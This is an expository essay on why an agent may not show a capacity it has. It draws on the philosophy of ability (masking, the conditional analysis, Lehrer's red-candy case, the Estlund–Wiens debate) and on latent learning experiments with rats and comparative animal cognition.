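# Why an agent does not do what it can: lack of motivation, unfavourable circumstances and limited resources

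## Capacities and the ways they fail to show

People and other agents often do less than they are able to do. A fluent speaker of French may go a week without speaking it, and a strong swimmer may stay on the beach. This matters when someone infers an ability from behaviour, as an examiner does from an exam script or an employer from a day's work, because poor performance can hide a real ability. It also matters when someone predicts behaviour from a known ability, because the agent may not use it.

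Suppose a woman is due to play the piano at a concert but does not play. She may not want to. The piano may be locked and the key lost. She may be exhausted after three recitals in three days. Or she may never have learned the piano. The audience hears silence in every case, but she clearly lacks the ability to play only if she never learned.

### Capacity and manifestation

A capacity, or ability, is a lasting feature of an agent or system because of which it would reliably do something if it tried in suitable conditions. A manifestation is an occasion when the agent exercises the capacity and it shows in what the agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) places abilities in a wide class of "powers", which also includes dispositions such as the fragility of a glass. Unlike other powers, abilities belong to agents and relate them to actions.

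The Megarians, a school of Greek philosophers, held that a thing has the capacity to act only while it is acting. Aristotle objected in the *Metaphysics* that, on this view, a man stops being a builder whenever he puts down his tools. But people acquire a skill by learning it and lose it through forgetfulness, accident or the passage of time, and none of these has happened to a builder who is resting. He can start building again at once, and the Megarians cannot explain how he got the skill back. Their view also implies that people go blind many times a day, whenever they stop seeing.

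The builder's quick return also suggests one kind of evidence for an unused capacity. A skill that takes years to learn but appears within a minute must have been there already. If the silent pianist plays a Chopin ballade as soon as someone doubles her fee, she was able to play it before the offer.

The word "reliably" excludes flukes. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, takes an example from the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, in which a typist who claims that she can type sixty words a minute means that she normally succeeds when she tries, not just that she once did so by luck. Jaster adds that abilities come in degrees of both achievement (the quality of what the agent produces) and reliability (how consistently she succeeds, and across how wide a range of circumstances). A pianist can improve by playing a sonata more beautifully, or by playing it equally well in cold halls and on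 bad instruments.

### General and specific ability

Philosophers distinguish an agent's general ability to do something, which she has whatever her current situation, from her specific ability to do it here and now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trained tennis player at the service line, with racquet and ball, who has the specific ability to serve. An equally trained player who is miles from any court and has no racquet has only the general ability.

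The pianist who does not care to play has both the general and the specific ability to play, because only her lack of interest stops her. If she were locked out of the piano, she would keep the general ability but lack the specific one. The woman who never learned to play has neither. The exhausted pianist surely keeps her general ability, but it is harder to say whether she has the specific ability to play tonight.

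Part of the difficulty is that the notion of a specific ability covers different conditions that a prediction has to distinguish. Jaster observes that writers often draw no explicit line between a lack of opportunity and an unfavourable state of the agent herself. A missing racquet is external to the player, while a broken leg, in an example from the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin, is part of the cyclist who cannot ride. The philosopher Ann Whittle describes a singer who freezes whenever her aunt is present, which seems to involve both. We can know that the pianist lacks the specific ability tonight without knowing why, and what she will do tomorrow depends on the reason.

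### The schema and its two conditions

One line connects a capacity with its manifestation:

*If S tries to do A in conditions C, S reliably does A.*

S is the agent, A is the action, and C is the conditions suitable for it. For the pianist, these are an open and playable piano, enough light, and nobody holding her arms. The "if" is subjunctive, so the schema concerns what S would do if she tried. Never trying is not enough to make the schema true of someone, since otherwise everyone who has never touched a piano would count as a pianist.

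Either condition in the if-clause can fail by itself. The pianist who does not care to play does not try, so the first condition is false. When the piano is locked, the second condition is false however hard she tries. Her failure to play is not evidence against the schema in either case, because the schema predicts that she will play only when both conditions hold. The woman who never learned can try her hardest at an open piano and still fail to play the sonata. Both conditions hold but the result does not follow, so the schema is false of her.

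If an agent has the capacity to do something, we can infer that they will do it when they try and the conditions are right. Someone who just sees that the agent did not do it can conclude only that the agent did not try, the conditions were wrong or the agent lacked the capacity. To conclude that the capacity was missing, the observer needs separate evidence that the agent tried and that the conditions were right. Even then, one failure is weak evidence, because someone with a capacity succeeds reliably but not always. A player who gets through a hard passage nine times in ten has a one in ten chance of breaking down on any attempt and, if the attempts are independent, a one in a thousand chance of breaking down three times in a row.

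The schema also indicates what to change to find out why S fails. More money or a better audience can affect whether S tries, and a locksmith can change the conditions. If neither helps but a year of lessons does, S probably lacked the capacity before. This assumes that someone has fixed C in advance. If "suitable conditions" just meant whatever conditions S succeeds in, the defender of a supposed capacity could explain away every failure.

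A defeater is anything that keeps an existing capacity from showing. It is motivational when the agent does not try, or does not try hard enough, to do what she can do. It is situational when she tries but her circumstances prevent the capacity from showing. The woman who never learned faces neither kind of defeater, because she lacks the capacity. These two labels are used here for convenience and are not an established pair. The same cases are discussed in much of the philosophical literature under "opportunity" and "masking".

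A mask is a condition that blocks the manifestation of a disposition or ability without removing it. The stock example is a crystal glass stuffed with styrofoam, which does not break when struck but is as fragile as ever. A locked piano masks a pianist's ability to play in roughly the same way. A pianist who does not care to play is more like a glass that nobody has struck. Some philosophers resist describing abilities this way. Randolph Clarke, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, points out that if something would stop an agent from acting, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to her, she is in an ordinary sense unable to act. The usual reply is that she lacks the specific ability but keeps the general one. That answers Clarke only if the general ability is at issue, which it is not when the question is whether the pianist can play for tonight's audience.

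Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, use "defeater" differently, for something that undermines the standing of a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes defeasibility, as a first approximation, as a belief's liability to lose some positive epistemic status, such as being justified, or to have that status downgraded. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) opens with the example of someone who takes a spoonful from a bowl marked "sugar", tastes salt in the coffee, and so loses the justification for believing that the bowl held sugar. A defeated capacity loses nothing comparable. A locked piano lid, for example, does not make a pianist less skilled.

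Both kinds of defeater can occur in the same case. A listener concludes from the silence that the woman cannot play, and then learns about the lock. The lock is a situational defeater of her capacity, while the information about it is an epistemologist's defeater of the listener's belief that she cannot play.

### Aristotle and Moore

A version of the schema appears in book Theta of Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, two chapters after the reply to the Megarians, where he distinguishes rational from non-rational powers. A non-rational power has one effect, which must follow when the thing that acts meets the thing it acts on in the appropriate way. A rational power can produce contrary effects. For example, a pianist uses the same skill to play a passage cleanly and to botch it convincingly in a comic sketch. If rational powers worked like non-rational ones, she would have to do both at once, which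 is impossible. So something else must determine which effect occurs, and Aristotle identifies it as "desire or will". He concludes that someone with a rational power must do what it enables her to do if she desires to do it and is in the circumstances in which she has the power. Replacing "desires" with "tries" and "must" with "reliably" gives nearly the schema.

Aristotle also considers adding "if nothing external prevents it" to his account of a power, but decides that this is superfluous. He argues that an agent has the power only under certain conditions, which already exclude external hindrances. It seems to follow that a pianist at a locked piano temporarily lacks the power to play, although the builder keeps his art while he rests. Both remarks can be true under the later distinction between general and specific abilities, since the builder keeps a general ability while the pianist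 lacks a specific one.

David Hume (1748, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) considered people free when they can move or stay still as they choose, and he granted this liberty to everyone "who is not a prisoner and in chains". G. E. Moore reached a similar idea through moral theory in *Ethics* (1912). The utilitarian theory he was stating compares an action with the others that the agent could have done instead, so he had to say which actions those are. He counted the ones that the agent could have done *if he had chosen*. He left open for the time being whether the agent could have made that choice.

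The conditional analysis of ability grew out of such remarks. It holds that an agent can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried, chose or intended to. Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, notes that Moore made several distinct suggestions and that this version is arguably the most influential. As expected, the analysis implies that the pianist who does not care to play can play, since she would if she chose to. It also implies that the locked-out pianist cannot play tonight, which is right for her specific ability but wrong for her general one. The schema avoids that result by mentioning conditions, much as Michael Fara's 2008 definition refers to a disposition to do A when, "in circumstances C", the agent tries to do A. Critics have challenged both directions of the simple analysis, most famously with the example of a person who cannot bring herself to choose the act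 at all.

Vetter raises a different difficulty, which is that people exercise many abilities without trying to. They scratch their noses while thinking about something else, and a cyclist on a wet road makes small corrections with no time to intend them. A pianist's individual finger movements are probably like this too. The schema is still defensible if it serves only as a test for whether a capacity is present, and makes no claim about what every exercise of a capacity consists in. Even as a test it has gaps, because trying interferes with some activities, such as fiddling absent-mindedly with one's jewellery.

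### The exhausted pianist

The pianist has an open piano in front of her but is exhausted. Exhaustion is a resource limit, meaning a bound on the memory, time, energy or computation available for a task. Such limits have no settled place in the schema.

Limited resources might be unfavourable circumstances that lie inside the agent. On this view, the conditions for playing a sonata include sleep as well as an open piano, and tonight the pianist has not slept enough. She will play well tomorrow without further practice, so tiredness cannot have taken away what she gained from practising. Common usage also supports the view. Jaster finds wide agreement that unfavourable temporary circumstances do not take away a general ability, and a broken leg is treated as such a circumstance. The difficulty is deciding how much the conditions may include. If they may include more energy than the pianist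 has tonight, why not more than she has ever had? With unlimited stamina she would play for forty hours without a break, and nobody credits her with the ability to do that.

Energy might instead be part of the capacity, so that a tired pianist has a smaller capacity. An exhausted pianist differs physically from a rested one, whereas a pianist locked out of her piano may be physically identical to the same woman at an open piano. Vihvelin calls an ability narrow if the agent has it in virtue of her internal constitution, so fatigue can alter a narrow ability but a lock on the piano cannot. Jaster describes two pianists of equal general ability, one of whom is shaky from too much coffee. The shaky pianist can still play the difficult piece, but less well, so she has the specific ability to a lower degree. This supports the view that energy is part of the capacity only for specific abilities,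 since Jaster stipulates that the two remain equal in general ability. A capacity that shrank every evening and grew back overnight would hardly be a lasting feature. The view is more plausible for permanent limits, such as hand span or the number of bars someone can hold in memory.

Fatigue can also be a reason not to try. Playing takes more effort when a pianist is tired, and she may judge, perhaps without putting it into words, that tonight's audience is not worth it. If she then stays in her chair or plays at half strength, her tiredness is a motivational defeater with a bodily cause. A large enough fee should get her to play at full strength the same evening. This account does not cover a pianist who is already trying as hard as she can and still stumbles.

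A higher fee should therefore help if tiredness gives the pianist a reason not to try, but should do little if tiredness is an unfavourable circumstance or reduces her capacity. No recital can settle which of those last two is right, because on either view she stumbles tonight whatever the fee and plays well after a night's sleep. The two views differ only over whether being rested belongs among the conditions C or whether tiredness temporarily reduces her capacity. Ernest Sosa's three-part account of competence treats the agent's momentary shape as a separate part, but someone who wants a prediction still has to decide which state of the agent to ask about. For example, a promoter who needs to know how she will play on the last night of a long tour should ask how she plays when tired, while a teacher wondering whether she needs more lessons should ask how she plays when rested.

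## Rats that learned a maze without showing it

Around 1930, psychologists at the University of California let hungry rats run a maze for days without finding anything at the end, and then put food there. The rats were soon avoiding most of the dead ends, which they could not have learned to do so quickly from scratch. Psychologists call this latent learning, meaning learning that hardly shows in an animal's behaviour until the animal has a reason to use it.

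The result mattered because many psychologists of the time thought that learning consisted of strengthening connections between stimuli and responses, and most of them thought that only a reward could do this. On that view, a rat that had never found food in a maze could not have learned the way to the end.

### When the food appeared

Hugh Blodgett published the first well-known experiment in 1929. His maze had six T-shaped units in a row, and at each one a rat could turn towards the next unit or into a blind alley. He ran hungry rats once a day and counted how often they entered the blind alleys. One group found food in the goal box from the first day. A second group first found food there on the seventh day, and a third group on the third day. Blodgett fed the unrewarded rats later, away from the maze, so they were hungry when they ran it.

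*Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento* (Croake, 1973), a review of the research on latent learning, reports that the unrewarded rats entered as many blind alleys on the seventh day as on the first, so they seemed to be learning nothing. Once they had found food, their errors fell almost immediately to the level of the rats that had found it from the start.

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a fourteen-unit maze over seventeen days. One group of rats always found food, another never did, and a third found it only from day 11. The first group made steadily fewer errors, while the second improved only slightly. The third group performed like the second for ten days and then improved sharply. The graph in Macmillan's *Latent Learning* shows this improvement on day 12, the earliest day the food could have affected their errors, because they first found it at the end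 of their eleventh run.

The drop is evidence of earlier learning because the always-fed rats needed many rewarded runs to reduce their errors, so one rewarded run is not enough to teach a rat fourteen turns. If the late-fed rats had learned nothing in ten days, their errors from day 12 should have declined as slowly as the always-fed rats' errors had from the start. Instead, they caught up at once. They must already have known much of the route but lacked a reason to take it, since an empty goal box is no better for a hungry rat than a blind alley. The lack of a reason was a motivational defeater, because the maze was open and the rats were able to run it with few errors.

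The results support the general claim that Ormrod (2008) attributes to Tolman, that reward affects whether an animal uses what it has learned. Ormrod also infers that the late-fed rats must have learned just as much in the first ten days as the always-fed rats, but the error counts do not quite establish that. Both groups ended with so few errors that a rat that knew the maze perfectly may have performed no better than one that knew it fairly well.

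### Hull's formula

Clark Hull of Yale, a leading stimulus-response theorist, tried to express the relation between learning and performance in an equation. As *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (2024) describes, he wanted to calculate the exact probability of each response on each trial. He did this with "intervening variables", which nobody can observe directly but which he tied to observable events. One was habit strength (*H*), the strength of the connection between a stimulus and a response. Another was drive (*D*), which rises, for example, with the number of hours since the animal last ate. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943) he multiplied them to get the animal's tendency to make the response, which he called reaction potential (*E*):

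*E = H × D*

Suppose *H* and *D* each range from 0 to 1, and a rat runs the correct route only if *E* is above 0.1. The numbers are invented, but Hull's theory did include a threshold of this kind. A well-trained rat that has just eaten its fill might have a habit strength of 0.8 and a drive of 0.02, so its *E* is 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. A hungry rat that has never seen the maze might have a habit strength of 0 and a drive of 0.9, so its *E* is 0. Neither rat runs the route, and an observer who sees only this cannot tell which of them has learned it. If the experimenter withholds food from the trained rat until its drive reaches 0.9, its reaction potential rises to 0.72 and it runs the route. Making the untrained rat hungrier does not raise its reaction potential, because its habit strength is 0.

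If Hull had added the two quantities instead of multiplying them, the trained rat would have scored 0.82 and the hungry untrained rat 0.9, so the untrained rat would have had the stronger tendency to run a route it had never learned.

However, this version of the formula does not explain Blodgett's results. His rats were hungry throughout, so their drive was already high, and any strong habit should have shown before the food arrived. Hull's theory also made it hard to explain how they could have acquired a strong habit, since habits grew only through reward. In a review of research on reward and punishment, Leo Postman (1947) explains that Hull thought a larger reward raised the limit towards which habit strength grows. In this theory, reward therefore affected behaviour through learning, which takes many trials, but the late-fed rats improved after only one.

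Croake credits the latent learning experiments with leading Hull to add a term for incentive (*K*), which depends on the reward that the animal has been finding:

*E = H × D × K*

A rat with a habit strength of 0.8 and a drive of 0.9 that keeps finding an empty box might have an incentive of 0.01, so its reaction potential is only about 0.007. If food raises the incentive to 0.9, the reaction potential rises to about 0.65, although the rat has learned nothing new about the turns. Kenneth Spence, another stimulus-response theorist, preferred to add drive and incentive before multiplying by habit strength. In his version, a hungry rat keeps some tendency to run a familiar route even when it expects nothing at the end. This fits the slight improvement of the never-fed rats, although multiplying all three would fit it too if their incentive were small but positive.

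Performance alone does not reveal how strong a habit is. Wagner and Thomas, in *Reward magnitude shifts*, trained one group of rats to run down an alley for large rewards and another for small ones, then gave both groups small rewards until they performed equally well. When they raised the reward for everyone, the rats that had earlier received large rewards sped up more quickly. The groups had differed all along, but the difference did not show while the reward was small. Punishment can hide a response in a similar way. Postman describes experiments in which rats that received shocks pressed a lever less often but resumed pressing when circumstances improved, so their rate of pressing just after the shocks was a poor guide to the lasting strength of the response.

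### Failed replications and hidden rewards

Some researchers who repeated Blodgett's experiment did not get his result. Croake lists six studies of this design with positive results, including Blodgett's own, and two failures, one by Reynolds and one by Meehl and MacCorquodale. He suggests that the failures may have come from using dry food instead of Blodgett's wet mash, and adds that Reynolds's rats had already run other mazes. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results, and a defender of latent learning could always find some difference between two experiments.

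The results were much less consistent when experimenters trained rats with one need and tested them with another. In a typical experiment, thirsty rats run a maze with water on one side and food on the other, and the experimenter later tests whether they go to the food when they are hungry. Croake counts eleven negative results and six positive ones. Despite the negative results, an experiment by Walker in 1951 suggests that thirsty rats do notice where the food is. After ten days of training, 95 per cent of his thirsty rats chose the path to the water. He then removed the water and kept running them, still thirsty, for seven days, until they chose each side half the time. When he made them hungry, they went to the food side significantly more often than chance. They had apparently learned where the food was, but a strong habit of going to the water would have hidden this if Walker had tested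 them a week earlier.

Another objection is that the rats did learn something before the food appeared, but had a reward other than food. Experimenters lifted the unfed rats out of the maze when they reached the goal box. If rats dislike mazes, reaching the box was rewarding because it led to their removal. MacCorquodale and Meehl proposed that getting out of a blind alley might also be rewarding, after their own unfed rats came to avoid the blind alleys.

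Several researchers tried to remove these rewards. Buxton put rats into the maze and took them out at varying points, so that no one place led to removal. Seward let rats explore a maze for half an hour on each of three days, fed them in one of the goal boxes, and then put them at the start. Most of them found their way to the food, while rats that had not explored the maze did no better than chance. Exploring may itself be rewarding, so Croake overstates the case in thinking that experiments like Seward's seem to have eliminated every possibility of reward during training. K. C. Montgomery reported in 1954 that rats learn which way to turn when the only reward is another maze to explore.

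Stimulus-response theorists could also explain the sudden drop in errors. Philip Jensen (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, sets out an account by Meehl and MacCorquodale. During the unrewarded runs, the habit of taking the correct path becomes slightly stronger than that of entering a blind alley. When the rat finds food, the maze begins to arouse a drive for food on top of the rat's ordinary hunger, and this added drive multiplies the difference. For example, suppose the two habits have strengths of 0.30 and 0.25. If drive multiplies both by 0.1, they differ by 0.005, and small random fluctuations in the rat's behaviour would outweigh the difference. If it multiplies them by 0.9, they differ by 0.045, which may be enough to settle most choices. This explanation does not require the "cognitive map", or knowledge of the layout, that Tolman thought rats acquired.

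Robert Jensen (2006) examined 48 introductory psychology textbooks in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*. He counts it as an error to state that the experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reward, or that behavioural theories could not account for them. But the sudden drop still supports the inference that the rats learned before they found the food, whether they acquired a map or slightly unequal habits, and whether or not being lifted out of the maze had rewarded them.

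Philip Jensen's objection does bear on that inference, because he questions whether the learning was really hidden. He cites evidence that rats begin to avoid blind alleys after as little as fifteen minutes in a maze without food. He thinks they do this because they tire of being confined there. In his experiments, rats that had explored a maze with blind alleys later did better than rats that had not, but exploring a version without blind alleys gave no such advantage. If unfed rats mostly learn to avoid dead ends, a careful observer could have seen some of that learning before the food arrived. The never-fed rats' slight improvement in Tolman and Honzik's experiment suggests the same. It is therefore safer to conclude that the unfed rats showed only a small part of what they had learned than that they showed none of it.

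### Comparing species

Croake also reports an experiment by James and Woodruff, who put 65 earthworms through a runway and a T-shaped maze without a reward and then introduced one. They found no sign that the worms had learned anything before the reward was introduced. Earthworms may be incapable of latent learning, but the reward may also have been too weak, or the worms may not have been able to tell the arms of the maze apart.

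In the 1960s, the American comparative psychologist M. E. Bitterman developed a method for such cases, which he called control by systematic variation. The experimenter varies the conditions within each species instead of trying to make them equal across species, which nobody knows how to do. A goldfish can live for weeks without food, while a shrew may die within a day, so equal hours of fasting do not make them equally hungry. There is also no way to match a pellet for a rat with a worm for a fish.

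One of his examples was reversal learning. An animal chooses between two targets, only one of which gives a reward. Once it has learned which, the experimenter switches the reward to the other target, and keeps switching it back and forth. Rats make fewer errors with each successive switch, but Bitterman's early experiments with fish found no such improvement. If a critic replies that the fish were not hungry enough, the experimenter can train several groups of fish, from barely hungry to very hungry. If one group improves with successive switches, fish can do it and hunger explains the original difference. If none of them improves, hunger is probably not the explanation, at least within the range tested. The experimenter can test the effects of reward size, the spacing of the trials and the apparatus in the same way.

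The method tests one suspicion at a time, and it needs many animals when conditions interact. Five levels of hunger, four sizes of reward and three kinds of apparatus make sixty combinations, or 600 fish at ten per group. Someone can also always propose a condition that nobody has varied. In this case the doubts were justified, because later experiments, some of them from Bitterman's own laboratory, found that goldfish improve over successive reversals under other training conditions.

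In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), the British psychologist Euan Macphail argued that nobody had demonstrated a difference in intelligence, in kind or degree, among non-human vertebrates. Fish, pigeons and monkeys perform differently in many tasks, but they also differ in what they can perceive, how they can move and what they want. Macphail called these contextual variables. He thought we should keep the null hypothesis that there is no difference in intellect until someone rules them out as the cause of a difference in performance. He attributed humans' advantage in intelligence to language.

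When Macphail restated his case in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1987, a common complaint in the published replies was that his hypothesis is too easy to protect. If an unnamed contextual variable can account for any difference, no experiment could count against it. This is the same fault as letting "suitable conditions" mean whatever conditions an agent succeeds in. Macphail can avoid it by naming the variable and letting someone test it, as Bitterman's method requires. Even then, a lack of proof that two species differ does not show that they are equal. It might justify a working assumption of equality, but a different starting assumption seems just as reasonable, given how much vertebrate brains vary.

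Other critics denied that there is a single general intelligence on which species could be equal. Some birds hide thousands of seeds and find them months later, which suggests a specialised memory that other birds lack. Macphail and Johan Bolhuis replied in 2001 that birds that store food do not consistently outperform other birds in laboratory tests of spatial memory. But those tests might also fail to bring out what the birds can do, which weakens the reply.

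In a 1985 study of whether species differ in applying a rule to new objects, Nicholas Mackintosh and his colleagues trained birds to pick whichever of two stimuli matched a sample. Jackdaws and jays applied the rule to new stimuli, but pigeons did not. Three years later, Anthony Wright and his colleagues trained pigeons with 152 different pictures instead of the usual handful, and these pigeons did apply the rule to pictures they had never seen. So pigeons can learn a general matching rule. Jackdaws and jays may still learn it more readily, since they needed far fewer examples, and that would count against Macphail's hypothesis, which excludes differences of degree as well as of kind.

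### Evidence from success and from failure

Food on the eleventh day gave Tolman and Honzik's rats a reason to use what they already knew, whereas the extra pictures probably taught Wright's pigeons the rule. The pigeons' success therefore shows that pigeons can learn the rule, but not that those in the earlier experiment already knew it. Success after a change of incentive reveals an existing capacity only if it comes too quickly for new learning to explain it and too reliably to be luck. Psychologists make the same inference when they pay people to do well in intelligence tests or raise the stakes in reasoning tests.

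Failure after a change of incentive is harder to interpret. In Hull's formula, reaction potential stays near zero if any of the three terms is near zero, so raising the incentive has no effect on a rat that is not hungry. The formula also does not cover every obstacle. Walker's rats would have kept choosing the water side out of habit, and a fish may fail because it cannot see the target.

Repeated failure is still evidence that an animal lacks a capacity. Suppose an animal with the capacity has a 30 per cent chance of showing it under each new set of conditions. The probability that it fails to do so under five sets is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, whereas an animal without the capacity is certain to fail all five times. Someone who initially thought the animal as likely as not to have the capacity should now put that probability at about one in seven. But this calculation treats the five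 tests as independent. If all five use a reward that the animal does not care about, the last four add almost nothing to the first. James and Woodruff's experiment therefore gives some reason to doubt that earthworms learn without reward, but failure with one kind of reward and two kinds of apparatus is far from proving that they cannot.

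## A person who cannot bring herself to take a red candy

Tolman and Honzik's rats used what they had learned once there was food at the end of the maze. But no ordinary reward will get some people to do certain things, even things as easy as picking up an object. It is less clear whether these people have an ability they are not using or lack the ability. Philosophers call this condition volitional incapacity, the inability to bring oneself to try, choose or intend to do something.

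### Lehrer's case

The American philosopher Keith Lehrer published the standard example in 1968. A host offers a guest a bowl of candy that includes small red sugar balls. The guest has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind her of drops of blood. Her arm works and the bowl is within reach, so she would take one if she chose to, but the aversion keeps her from choosing to. *Ability and Volitional Incapacity* (Southwood and Gilabert, 2016) quotes Lehrer's verdict that such a person is "utterly unable to touch one".

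This is a problem for the conditional analysis, on which people can do whatever they would do if they tried or chose to. The argument has five steps:

1. If the guest chose to take a red candy, she would take one.
2. So, according to the conditional analysis, she can take one.
3. She is unable to choose to take one.
4. She can take one only by choosing to.
5. So she is unable to take one.

Steps 2 and 5 contradict each other. An analysis of ability has to hold in every possible case, so Lehrer needs only a possible case in which steps 1, 3 and 4 are all true, not a real person. Step 1 is hard to deny, because if the guest has chosen to take a candy, she has already overcome the only thing in her way. Step 4 is part of the story. A defender of the analysis therefore has to deny either that she is unable to choose or that this inability makes her unable to act.

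The guest, too, would reliably succeed if she tried to take a red candy, so the schema implies that she has the capacity and that her aversion is a motivational defeater. That seems right for her general ability, since she picks up green candies without trouble. But it does not settle whether she has the specific ability to take a red one from this bowl now.

An obvious repair is to add that the agent must also be able to choose or try. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, argues that this works better for choosing than for trying. Choosing is one kind of act, so a defender can explain the ability to choose separately and use the conditional for all other acts. But philosophers who put trying in the if-clause usually mean only acting with a certain aim, whether or not one succeeds. Asking whether the guest can try to take the candy then amounts to asking whether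 she can act, which is what the analysis was supposed to explain.

Two other repairs avoid the word "able". In 1967 Roderick Chisholm required only that nothing make it causally impossible for the agent to try. Kittle shows that this is too weak with the example of Kasumi, who has a 0.01 per cent chance of getting a phone call at 1.05 telling her she has won a car. If the call came, she would only need to confirm her details to claim the prize. The call does not come. Nothing makes it causally impossible for her to confirm her details at 1.06, but it is never in her power to claim a prize she has not heard of.

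Matthew Mandelkern and his colleagues proposed in 2017 that trying must be "practically available", meaning roughly that the agent could reasonably decide to try. They suggest that Lehrer's guest may be so phobic that she cannot even consider taking a red candy. Kittle replies that people can have a phobia without realising it. A guest might calmly conclude that she should take a red candy, and only then discover that she cannot make herself reach for it.

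### Southwood and Gilabert's dilemma

The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin accepts that the guest cannot choose to take the candy but denies that she is therefore unable to take it. In 2004 Vihvelin discussed a similar case from Susan Wolf, in which a woman attacked on a dark street is too frightened even to consider screaming. Vihvelin thinks that the woman can scream, because she knows how to and does not have laryngitis, but that she cannot *bring herself* to. People who say that she cannot scream are, on this view, confusing the ability to scream with the ability to bring oneself to scream. By the same reasoning, the guest can take the candy but cannot bring herself to.

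Southwood and Gilabert assume that bringing oneself to do something means acting on the mental act that appears in the if-clause of the conditional analysis. They argue that Vihvelin's reply fails whichever mental act she picks.

Suppose first that the choice in the conditional analysis is deliberate, meaning that the agent reaches it by reasoning. Terror may stop the woman from reasoning but still leave her able to scream spontaneously, so Vihvelin is right that she can scream even though she cannot bring herself to. However, the analysis now gives the wrong answer in other cases. A friend throws a cricket ball at you as you come through her front door. You can catch it, but if you stopped to deliberate, it would smash the vase beside you. The analysis therefore implies that you cannot catch the ball.

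Vihvelin might instead mean choice of any kind, including the snap choice involved in catching a ball. Southwood and Gilabert assume that every intentional action requires a choice in this broad sense. If so, someone who is incapable of choosing to scream has no way to scream intentionally, and it is hard to see how she could still be able to scream. Vihvelin could reject this reasoning, but it is also the obvious way to show that the woman cannot bring herself to scream. By rejecting it, Vihvelin would also lose her explanation of why people make the mistake.

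The deliberate-choice half of the dilemma has a gap, because the analysis and the account of bringing oneself to act need not use the same mental act. A defender could say that people can do whatever they would do if they chose to, deliberately or not, and that they bring themselves to do something when they choose it deliberately. This gives the right answers about the cricket ball and a woman whose terror stops only her reasoning. It does not help with a guest who cannot choose a red candy at all, so Lehrer's original problem remains.

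The other half depends on what "incapable" of choosing means. Southwood and Gilabert say it should not mean "unable" in the sense the analysis is trying to explain, since this would start a regress in which being able to choose consists in choosing if one chooses to choose. They suggest it might mean being robustly disposed not to choose. But that is not enough to make someone unable to act. Estlund (2015), in *Reply to Wiens*, imagines that causes in the world guarantee that he will never care at all about drinking Mountain Dew, a soft drink. He will never drink it, but this hardly shows that he can't. Southwood and Gilabert therefore need a stronger sense of "incapable", which they do not supply.

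Vihvelin could also treat "she cannot bring herself to scream" as just another way of saying that the woman is incapable of choosing to scream. The sentence would then be true by definition, and Vihvelin could assert it without accepting that the woman is unable to scream. So the dilemma does not refute Vihvelin's reply, but she still has to explain why the ordinary judgement that the woman is unable to scream is mistaken. The woman's healthy throat and knowledge of how to scream establish her general ability, which nobody doubted, but not her specific ability to scream while terrified.

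Southwood and Gilabert instead favour applying the conditional analysis only to actions for which the agent has no volitional incapacity. This protects the analysis from Lehrer's example, but only because the analysis no longer applies to the guest.

### Estlund and Wiens on giving up

David Estlund, a political philosopher, is mainly interested in what justice can require of people. Suppose a theory of justice requires everyone to work as productively as possible for equal pay. A critic might object that people are too selfish to be able to do this, and that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. In 2011 Estlund granted that "ought" implies "can" but denied that selfishness makes people unable to comply. His example is Bill, who is lazy and cannot bring himself to take his rubbish all the way to the kerb. Bill is still required to take it there, so if "ought" implies "can", he must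 be able to.

Estlund also gave an account of ability that fits this verdict. On his account, a person can do something if and only if she would tend to succeed if she tried and did not give up. Without the condition about not giving up, a man who sets out for the kerb with his rubbish each week and drops it halfway would count as unable to get there. Estlund sets aside addictions, extreme phobias and other disorders, so he does not claim that Lehrer's guest can take the candy.

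Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, objects that people give up in importantly different ways. Danny starts to write a book but drops it after a week because he finds it hard work. Claudia keeps going for a year, through many setbacks, until despair and a lack of confidence make her stop. A couple of years later she tries again with a new idea and the same thing happens, and it happens again several more times. Wiens thinks that Claudia is unable to write a book, even though her prose is impeccable, whereas Danny may well be able to. He proposes that someone can do something if and only if she would tend to succeed given repeated good-faith attempts. Danny has never made such an attempt, so we do not know whether he would succeed. Claudia has made several, and they failed because she lacked the stamina and confidence to go on.

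Wiens uses the same idea to argue that a whole society can be unable to do something. In the example, Maggie lives under a ruthless dictator who would fall if two per cent of the population joined a sustained protest, although nobody knows this. Over several years she repeatedly resolves to tell her husband or a close friend that she wants to resist, but each time she is too afraid to speak. Wiens concludes that if she is typical of the most committed two per cent, her society is unable to build a democracy and so is not required to.

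Estlund replies that good-faith effort is the wrong test, and gives the example of Tal, a lawyer who gives up his practice to write a book. After months of hard work, he misses the law so much that he reluctantly goes back to it. Tal tried hard and would probably make the same decision again, but he has simply decided not to write a book. In another of Estlund's examples, Janna rightly believes that she must not invest in apartheid South Africa. She holds out for a long time, forgoing tens of thousands of dollars that she can afford to lose, and then invests. Wiens's test seems to imply that she was unable to keep holding out and did nothing wrong. It might even excuse cruelty by people who sincerely tried but failed to resist their cruel impulses.

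Estlund allows that strong motives can destroy an ability. On a very high ladder, most people reach a point where they strongly prefer not to climb further, but in his view they are still able to. Higher up, fear may stop them from thinking clearly or make their muscles seize up. They are then unable to climb, because continuing to try would not get them any further. Maggie is unable to speak if fear has this effect on her, but she is still able to if she merely stops trying because she is afraid.

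Wiens (2016), in *Rejoinder to Estlund*, answers that Tal stopped because he came to prefer being a lawyer. Claudia, on the other hand, might conclude on calm reflection that writing a book is the best thing she could do with her life, and still be unable to make herself continue. Wiens says he could amend his test to distinguish the two cases, though he does not work out how. About Janna, he points out that Estlund starts from her obligation and infers that she must be able to meet it. We could just as well start from what she is able to do and infer her obligations. He suspects that people feel sure of Janna's obligation only because they already assume she could have held out. He makes the same complaint about the example of Bill.

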